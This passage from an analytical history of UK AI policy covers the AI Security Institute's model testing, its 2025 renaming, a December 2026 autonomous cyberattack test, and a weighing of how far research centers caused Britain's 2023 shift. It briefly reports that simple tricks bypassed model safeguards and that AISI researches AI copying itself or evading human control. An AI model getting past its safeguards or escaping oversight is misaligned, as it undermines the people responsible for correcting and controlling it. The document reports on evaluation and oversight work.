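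By May 2024 AISI had tested one frontier model before its release, as the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget. The model may have been Google's Gemini Ultra. People familiar with that test told TIME that it found no significant new risks. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that AISI also tested o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, respectively, before release. In its first published results, from tests of models already on the market in April 2024, AISI found that even basic tricks could get past the models' safeguards.

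*Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reported that AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 and described three main methods. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model for a quick estimate of its abilities. Experts in a particular threat question it at length. The third method resembles a medical trial. People such as novices or computer science students attempt a potentially harmful task with a model's help, and researchers measure how much it improves their results. This method addresses how much a model actually helps an attacker, a question officials had left open in 2023.

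Ilott and Leung also said that AISI's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the institute could not publish all the results because some were sensitive. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science was not good enough to rule out every risk. He thought some of the necessary experiments could only take place at the companies, at least with the access AISI had then. He said AISI would ask for model weights again if it needed them.

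### The change of name in 2025

In February 2025, Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services at the same time. Meyer connected the change to Britain's wish to stay close to the Trump administration, which disliked the language of AI safety. Both countries had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week.

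Hogarth said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". This is hard to reconcile with the government's statement at its launch, which named bias and misinformation among the risks it would explore. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Rachovitsa made a similar criticism from the standpoint of human rights law in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She noted that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" in its public materials with the vaguer "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes.

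In 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, including whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade human control. Meyer was therefore wrong about part of the prediction, that AISI no longer appeared to be concerned with AI escaping human control. The narrower remit mainly hurt the critics who had complained about present harms before Bletchley, because the government dropped some of the few promises it had made to them.

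AISI continued to grow under its new name. In 2026 it said it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for outside research. Leung became its vice-chair that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By November its directors were Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's AI adviser.

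### The cyber test of December 2026

AISI's most striking result came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it used to test whether AI could carry out a cyberattack without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one did not. Three OpenAI models attempted it:

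| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Zoete wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to complete a much easier test, on a small, weakly defended network.

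The conditions favored the models in some ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A member of the public would therefore not get the same results from the released product. But a perfect record on a well-secured network is strong evidence of what the models could do, which was what AISI was testing. It also shows how much agents had improved since ARC Evals' study, in which none could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

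The time and money spent on a test can change its result, though. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning in July that cheap tests can make a model look less capable than it is. Shevlane and colleagues had described this problem of hidden abilities, which makes a minimum testing period more important. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model later that month. AISI published its results after the release, on 1 December, and said they supported OpenAI's decision to rate the model "Critical", a category in the company's own safety policy.

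### What AISI can do with its results

AISI has carried out the technical half of the May 2023 proposal on a large scale, but there has been much less progress on the other half, in which test results would determine what companies may do.

| Proposal in May 2023 | Britain at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | AISI's main work |
| Test models for alignment | Active research, but no reliable assurance for much more capable systems |
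| Let outsiders test before release | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Test during training and pause if necessary | Up to the company |
| Tell outsiders about the results | Partly; AISI publishes some and withholds others |
| Require outside audits | No |
| Prevent the release of models that pose extreme risks | No power to do so |

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British policy in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. Among other things, it said Britain lacked legal powers to get access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, and a power to stop dangerous activity. Shevlane and colleagues had raised most of these subjects three and a half years earlier.

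Without such powers, AISI depends on the companies it tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) called AISI highly effective but said its way of working, built on early access, had been "under threat" because it relied on leading developers' goodwill. TIME reported in 2025 that AISI often didn't disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. Critics could see AISI as a publicly funded helper to some very rich companies, which remained free to release whatever they liked.

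AISI's leaders have accepted part of this criticism. Irving said that it was hard to avoid wanting to preserve good relations with the companies "if you're in a purely voluntary regime". In their defense, the leaders argue that governments need their own experts to have any say in the technology, and that test results give ministers evidence for deciding when to intervene. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, citing its parent ministry's annual report. Companies have good reason to fix such flaws, which could embarrass them or harm their customers. A finding that a model was too dangerous to release at all would test their goodwill much more, and there is no public case of AISI persuading a company to withhold a model.

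AISI has had clearer influence on ministers. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also thought AI capable of improving itself without people had come much closer in recent months.

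Burnham had the letter published the next day and repeated its warnings to a parliamentary committee. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. AISI would publish details of new standards for other countries to discuss. The government also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But Burnham still only asked the companies to be transparent, and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models.

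Legal powers to inspect AI companies and test their models may follow. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give AISI a basis in law, which they called a critical step toward the power and independence it needed. In October 2026, ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Burnham promised on 30 November to pass the Bill, but his office's summary covered essential services, data centers and IT providers, and did not mention powers to inspect AI developers.

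## How far the centers caused the shift and how far AI progress did

Britain went from a light-touch white paper on AI to a state institute for testing advanced models in about seven months. Participants, critics and historians have offered five main explanations: the shock of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the warnings of company heads, Rishi Sunak's own ambitions, the work of a few well-placed advisers, and the ideas and former staff of the Oxford and Cambridge centers. More than one can be true, since a prime minister can want a legacy and also be alarmed by a new technology, but they imply different answers about what would have happened without the centers.

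### Who holds which explanation

In their history of British AI regulation, Ritchie and colleagues give the main role to ChatGPT. They call its release a watershed because many people were using an advanced model for the first time, and because one system could do so many kinds of work. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. This account is more credible because its three authors would have gained more from a history that put GovAI near the center of events. The history comes from GovAI, which depends on donors who want to see results, and one of the authors, Markus Anderljung, also helped lead the July 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI. However, people who advise governments also have reasons not to boast.

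Other accounts put more weight on the company heads who discussed existential threats with Sunak in May 2023. Much of this evidence comes from journalists' anonymous sources, who may have exaggerated the importance of conversations they knew about. The executives gained standing from being consulted by the government on safety, and critics suspected them of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. Their warnings could still have persuaded Sunak, and the joint statement of 24 May is public proof that the conversation took place.

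A third group of writers starts with Sunak. Gill (2023) wrote *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a week before the summit. He suggested that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might see AI as "his best chance at a lasting legacy" and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But he also advised readers to take Sunak at his word, because the summit was unlikely to win votes. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI summit promising start*, worried about a "flashy spectacle for a government on the wane". In an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government, Ciaran Martin called the summit "something of a coup" for Sunak, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain lead on AI.

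After the summit, Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* mentioned speculation that Sunak wanted a job in Silicon Valley. He later took a post at Anthropic, but ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the role. While in office, he had met the company only at the May roundtable and perhaps at large events, and he said that it approached him after he had stepped down as opposition leader. The committee also called him "the driving force" behind the summit. Ambition explains well why he wanted to lead on something, but not why he chose dangerous AI models over, say, AI in medicine.

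A few advisers may have helped him choose. Henry de Zoete passed on the companies' warnings, according to the *New Statesman*, and Matt Clifford and Nitarshan Rajkumar helped to prepare the summit. The people who credit them include former colleagues and later employers, so their influence is probably somewhat exaggerated. But only a handful of people in Downing Street and the technology ministry worked on this in the spring of 2023, so any of them could have made a real difference.

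Critics make the strongest claims for the influence of the movement around the centers. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, complain of a "general encroachment of effective altruist ideas, personnel, and money" into politics and philanthropy. They work for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems and competes with safety groups for attention. Crooked Timber (2023), a blog written mostly by academics, argues that the summit's idea of safety focused on dangers "hundreds of years from now". The timescale is wrong, because Clifford expected much more powerful models within a year and the Taskforce was already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks.

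*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* makes a scholarly version of the critics' claim. It treats effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and AI safety researchers as one "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs whom officials consult when they are unsure. It argues that news coverage of existential risk spurred policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to this community for solutions, and notes that the community's ideas became globally important in under a year. If so, the centers' network was already in place when officials sought help. But this was also just after ChatGPT's release, so the speed of the change can't show whether the network or the chatbot caused it.

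### The centers' claims about their own influence

British universities have a financial reason to describe their researchers as influential. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment, helps decide how public research money is shared out and rewards effects outside academia. The University of Cambridge's REF submission about CSER, *Existential Risk*, credits the center's "research and lobbying activity" with making governments and AI businesses around the world pay more attention to existential risk and introduce measures against it.

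The most specific British results in the submission are a parliamentary group on future generations and a draft bill on the same subject. A CSER-supervised paper recommended such a group in 2018, and CSER researchers then created it with MPs and peers and ran its secretariat for a year. The group's coordinator said it would not exist without the center's research, and Lord Bird, who led the campaign for the bill, said much the same about his campaign. Cambridge collected these statements to support its case, but they come from people in a position to know. They are evidence of fairly modest power, since a parliamentary group can hold inquiries but can't set policy or spend public money.

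Oxford made the broader claim that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and related work at FHI had changed public understanding of AI and led to new policy. It reported that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies. A further Oxford submission, *AI*, covered research from 2013 to 2020 by eight people, including Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel. The university had also used Bostrom's work in the previous assessment, in REF's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*. All these submissions predate ChatGPT, so they can't show what caused the events of 2023. They are useful mainly as a record of what the centers could claim beforehand.

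FHI's own final report is more restrained than the university's submissions. In it, Sandberg writes that eight members of staff had addressed Parliament, that a minister had praised *Future Proof* in a speech, and that several junior researchers had gone on secondment to government to advise on technology. He also recalls that many of the institute's subjects "once elicited sneers of derision" before people took them seriously. But he says that FHI was often not the only early group in a field, and that many of its associates did most of the work of building the field. His accounts of the institute's last years and its work on AI governance do not mention the Taskforce or Bletchley.

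FHI was too weak by then to lead such an effort. Oxford's philosophy faculty had barred it in 2020 from raising money or hiring, and its lead researchers and many junior ones had left. In late 2023, around the time of the summit, the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

GovAI was growing and could claim more credit. Its report on 2023 calls that year "the moment we had spent years preparing for". But the report also says that policymakers had awakened to AI's possible effects "quite abruptly", which fits a sudden shock better than a long campaign of persuasion. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* says that the first international report on AI risks, the EU's code of practice and companies' voluntary safety frameworks all drew on the work or expertise of GovAI researchers.

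Open Philanthropy was both the main reader of such claims and the main donor. GovAI named it as its largest funder, and the foundation recommended £4 million over three years for CLTR, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience General Support*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2024) mostly lists its briefings, workshops and evidence to Parliament, which are easier to verify than their effects. One item is a set of AI policy proposals dated 22 September 2022, ten weeks before ChatGPT came out.

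GovAI and CLTR can show that they had contact with officials, and CLTR can show that its contact began early. Neither they nor Sandberg says that a center persuaded Sunak to change course. All of them had reasons to claim such a success, so their silence is fairly good evidence that they did not know of one.

### Whether, when and in what form

Saying that the centers caused the shift could mean that, without them, the government would not have acted, would have acted later, or would have acted differently. Each claim needs different evidence.

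The best evidence that Britain would not have acted at all without the centers would be a minister or official attributing the decision to a center's advice, but none is known to have done so. It would also be evidence if a similar country without such a network had seen the same advances in AI and done nothing.

If the centers affected the timing of the shift, policy should have changed soon after one of them published a report or briefed the government, at a time when AI was not already in the news. If ministers ignored years of reports and then acted within months of a famous product's release, the release better explains the timing.

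The form of the policy is the hardest part to trace. A testing institute is evidence of the centers' influence if they proposed government testing before others did, or if officials took the idea from them. It is much weaker evidence if the companies were proposing the same thing. A policy is also weak evidence of a group's influence if ministers left out that group's main requests.

### Britain before and after ChatGPT

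In the decade before ChatGPT's release, from 2012 to 2022, Britain had at least two of the centers, and they reached fairly high levels of government. In 2014 the government's chief scientific adviser published an annual report that included a chapter by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord on managing existential risk from new technologies. The Government Office for Science, which produced that report, also wrote the 2023 paper on future AI risks. According to Sandberg, a prime minister quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations. In policy, this led to a few sentences in the 2021 strategy but no dedicated program.

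ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and less than seven months later Sunak had a £100 million taskforce working on AI safety. This timing strongly suggests that AI progress, more than the centers, determined when the shift happened. It also shows that the centers' good access to policymakers and well-developed argument had not been enough to bring it about earlier.

But it can't show that the earlier work had no effect. Officials may have learned about the subject over many years and used that knowledge only when the technology changed. Other things had changed too. Sunak had more connections in Silicon Valley than his predecessors and badly needed economic growth. Sandberg thinks the Covid pandemic had already made decision-makers more alert to global risks, which would have made any warning about AI easier to believe in 2023 than in 2013.

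The comparison also makes it harder to explain the shift by AI progress alone. AI had been improving quickly throughout the decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go, and OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, but neither advance led Britain to set up a safety unit. The difference in late 2022 was partly publicity, because anyone could try ChatGPT and form an opinion of it. Even then, the white paper ministers published four months later called specific rules for such models premature.

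Some of the pressure on the government came from politicians with no known connection to the centers. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee that dismissed talk of superintelligence in 2018, said the government's plan amounted to "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and would do nothing about AI development where no regulator existed. A government that wanted to look less passive could have responded to this criticism without drawing on Bostrom's work.

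### Other governments in 2023

The United States, the European Union, France and Japan saw the same products in 2023 without FHI, CSER and GovAI on their doorstep. All of them did something:

- The United States had the companies' voluntary promises of July and President Biden's order of October, and it announced its own safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit.
- The European Parliament added duties for providers of general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in June.
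- France joined Germany and Italy in resisting strict rules for foundation models. According to Cooley's *Beyond the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), a law firm's review, the three reportedly proposed "mandatory self-regulation".
- Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies, which agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers two days before Bletchley.

Britain would very probably have done something about advanced AI in 2023 even without the centers. But other governments responded so differently that the new AI models can't have determined the form of any country's policy.

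Britain spent far more on its institute than the US or the EU spent on theirs, and it made loss of control one of the summit's two main risks. Both choices fit the centers' interests well. But Britain introduced no new law, even though researchers at GovAI and CLTR wanted binding rules. Cooley notes that the King's Speech of 7 November 2023 contained no AI bill, despite continued pressure from a House of Commons committee. Gill's simpler explanation is that post-Brexit Britain would want to offer "a flexible, imaginative alternative to a rules-bound EU". An expert institute without legal powers fits that description.

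Related networks were active in the other places too, which weakens the comparison. Müller and Spielkamp report that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The result was mixed. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observed that the senators' plan had a section on safeguards but drew attention mainly for its focus on innovation.

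Some features of Biden's order also seem to match the concerns of safety researchers, who worried about engineered diseases. CSIS points out that developers had to report models trained mainly on biological data at a lower level of computing power than other models. GovAI also advised American officials on chip exports and other subjects.

In Europe, Cambridge claimed that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's AI white paper, through two written submissions and talks with an expert group. The Future of Life Institute says in its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) that it helped to shape the AI Act. Both organizations have an interest in claiming influence, and many other groups lobbied on the same law. Even so, neither the US nor the EU can be used to show what Britain would have done without the centers. Japan might be a better comparison, but it acted mainly through the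 G7, which includes Britain and the United States.

After 2023, AI kept improving and GovAI kept growing, but official interest fell. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone describes how concern "waxed and waned dramatically" between Bletchley and the Paris summit of February 2025, where US vice president JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. She lists changes of government, competing priorities and a greater sense of competition among the possible reasons. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the AI safety movement in the United States and China, Kalish likewise argues that great-power rivalry limited what the movement could achieve in either country. If either AI progress or the centers' strength alone had decided policy, official interest should have kept rising, so politics evidently mattered a good deal too.

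### The same questions for each case

The table applies three tests to the cases where a center's influence is most plausible. A source is "sufficient" if it could have produced roughly the same result alone. The last column is a judgment about something nobody can observe.

| Case | Documented channel from a center? | Another sufficient source? | Different without the center? |
|---|---|---|---|
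| Long-term risk in the 2021 AI strategy | Weak: a footnote to an article Dafoe co-wrote before founding GovAI | Yes: a Downing Street adviser who knew the field | Perhaps in wording |
| Downing Street's turn, March to June 2023 | None known, apart from one signature on the pause letter | Yes: new models, company heads, Hinton | Probably not |
| Taskforce and AISI staff | Yes: Jade Leung and Shahar Avin, both after the turn | Mostly: companies, universities, American nonprofits | Somewhat, chiefly through Leung |
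| The term "frontier AI" | Yes: the July 2023 paper | Yes: the companies, whose wording was closer | Probably not |
| October 2023 safety practices | Yes: officials thanked GovAI | Partly: companies had promised six of the nine | Probably less detailed |
| October 2023 risk papers | Yes: about 4% of works cited, and three experts consulted | Yes, for nearly every claim | Very little |
| Loss of control as a summit risk | Yes: Bostrom's chapter supports one key step | Yes: Omohundro, Carlsmith, Bengio | Possibly in prominence |
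| The Bletchley summit | Yes: GovAI's memos and secondments | Yes: Sunak and the company heads | In details, if at all |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes: three of 21 authors of the May 2023 proposal, and later Leung | Yes: ARC Evals and the companies | Somewhat, in speed and quality |

The centers had few known links to Sunak's change of direction, which he had already made by June 2023. Their documented ties to government became much stronger after that, when officials needed people who could draft safety practices and design tests, and GovAI in particular could offer some. This later help is not evidence that GovAI produced the original decision.

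The table probably understates private influence. TIME reported that Jess Whittlestone, who had worked at CSER before joining CLTR, spent much of her time advising British officials in the months before the summit. Footnotes rarely record such conversations. If the drafters kept loss of control in the summit's scope because someone like her had explained it well, the table would not show that influence.

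But the tests also favor the centers in one respect, because any documented channel counts as a "yes" even if it had no effect on officials. GovAI staff, for example, worked inside the Cabinet Office in 2022 while the government adopted a policy that did not address their main concern.

### Ready-made proposals and the opening of a window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists work on their proposals for years, whether or not politicians care about the problem. Then a disaster or a new government opens what he called a policy window, and someone with good connections presents a proposal as a solution to the problem before the window closes. He also argued that prominent politicians have the most control over which subjects get attention, while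 academics, researchers and career officials have more influence over which options are considered.

This division of labor fits Britain in 2023 fairly well. Sunak, the company heads and the press put AI risk on the agenda, and researchers then had a chance to suggest what to do about it. Clifford and de Zoete had the connections to bring the two groups together. The proposal that outsiders test models before release also had the qualities Kingdon thought success required. It was workable and affordable, and it suited ministers who disliked regulation because it required no new law.

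The model fits the centers' stock of proposals less well. Some of the most useful papers came out after the window had already opened. Researchers published the plan for testing dangerous capabilities in May 2023 and the paper on frontier regulation in July. GovAI admitted in its report on that year that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". It had plenty of research on why AI might be dangerous but far fewer plans that a minister could adopt right away.

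Ministers also ignored many existing proposals. They did not revive Ord's plan for new risk units across Whitehall, which was at least two years old. They modeled the Taskforce on the government's own unit that had bought Covid vaccines. Anthropic was supplying ideas too. *On the UK Summit* records that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed on 5 July how the Taskforce might evaluate frontier models, five days before GovAI's researchers published their suggestions for the summit.

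There was also a larger set of rival proposals, which addressed the harms of existing AI. Brent Mittelstadt, in his comments for the University of Oxford, had accused the summit of ignoring these proposals. Many of them required regulators to enforce rules against companies, which the government had just decided against. Having proposals ready was clearly not enough, and ministers chose the ones that fitted their existing policy.

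GovAI may have been better prepared to supply people than plans. It hosted 24 researchers on three-month fellowships in 2023, twice as many as in the previous year, and some former fellows later worked at AISI. They held few of the well-known posts, but a new institute also needs junior staff who already understand the subject. This contribution is easy to miss because Kingdon's model gives more weight to ideas than to training.

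### Whether the causes can be separated

The AI companies, treated so far as a source separate from the centers, had been in contact with them for years. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind, and FHI circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* there. Elon Musk, one of FHI's donors, founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015. Clark and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with others after a workshop run by FHI and CSER led to it.

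Staff moved in the same direction, as Dafoe and Leung had. In early 2023 Anne le Roux, from GovAI's founding team, became chief of staff to Anthropic's president. CSER advised the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. On this view, when company heads and scientists warned Sunak in 2023, they were passing on ideas that had come partly from the centers. The table would then be unfair, because it treats people who learned from the centers as an independent source.

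The objection is a good one, but contact is weaker evidence of influence than it seems. Hassabis may have accepted FHI's invitation because he already took the risks of AI seriously. DeepMind was founded four years before *Superintelligence* came out, and Yudkowsky and others had been making similar arguments outside the universities. The founders could have come across the idea without FHI, though perhaps later or in a form that was easier to dismiss.

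It is also hard to say who influenced whom. Cambridge reported in its submission that OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results in 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", which came from the 2018 report. But Clark and Amodei were working at OpenAI when they helped write that report, so Cambridge can claim only part of the credit.

The centers' indirect influence explains little about the timing. The executives had known the arguments for years by May 2023, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn the public nine years after *Superintelligence* appeared. New models gave them a reason to speak and made ministers more willing to listen. The centers may well have affected the content of the warnings, such as the comparison with nuclear war and the emphasis on AI systems that escape control, though this is where their influence is hardest to separate from the effect of AI progress.

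The centers may have contributed to the technology as well as to the companies' warnings about it. Musk took the danger of AI seriously and helped to start OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it with a method that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano had worked on after their time at FHI. These links mean that the centers and AI progress were not entirely independent causes of Britain's shift. They don't make FHI responsible for the shock of ChatGPT's release in 2022, because other laboratories would very likely have produced something similar.

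Historians may eventually learn more about the decision itself. Officials' emails and briefing notes from the spring of 2023 would show who first suggested a summit on AI safety and whose papers Sunak had read. Under Britain's twenty-year rule for government records, most of them should reach the National Archives in the early 2040s.
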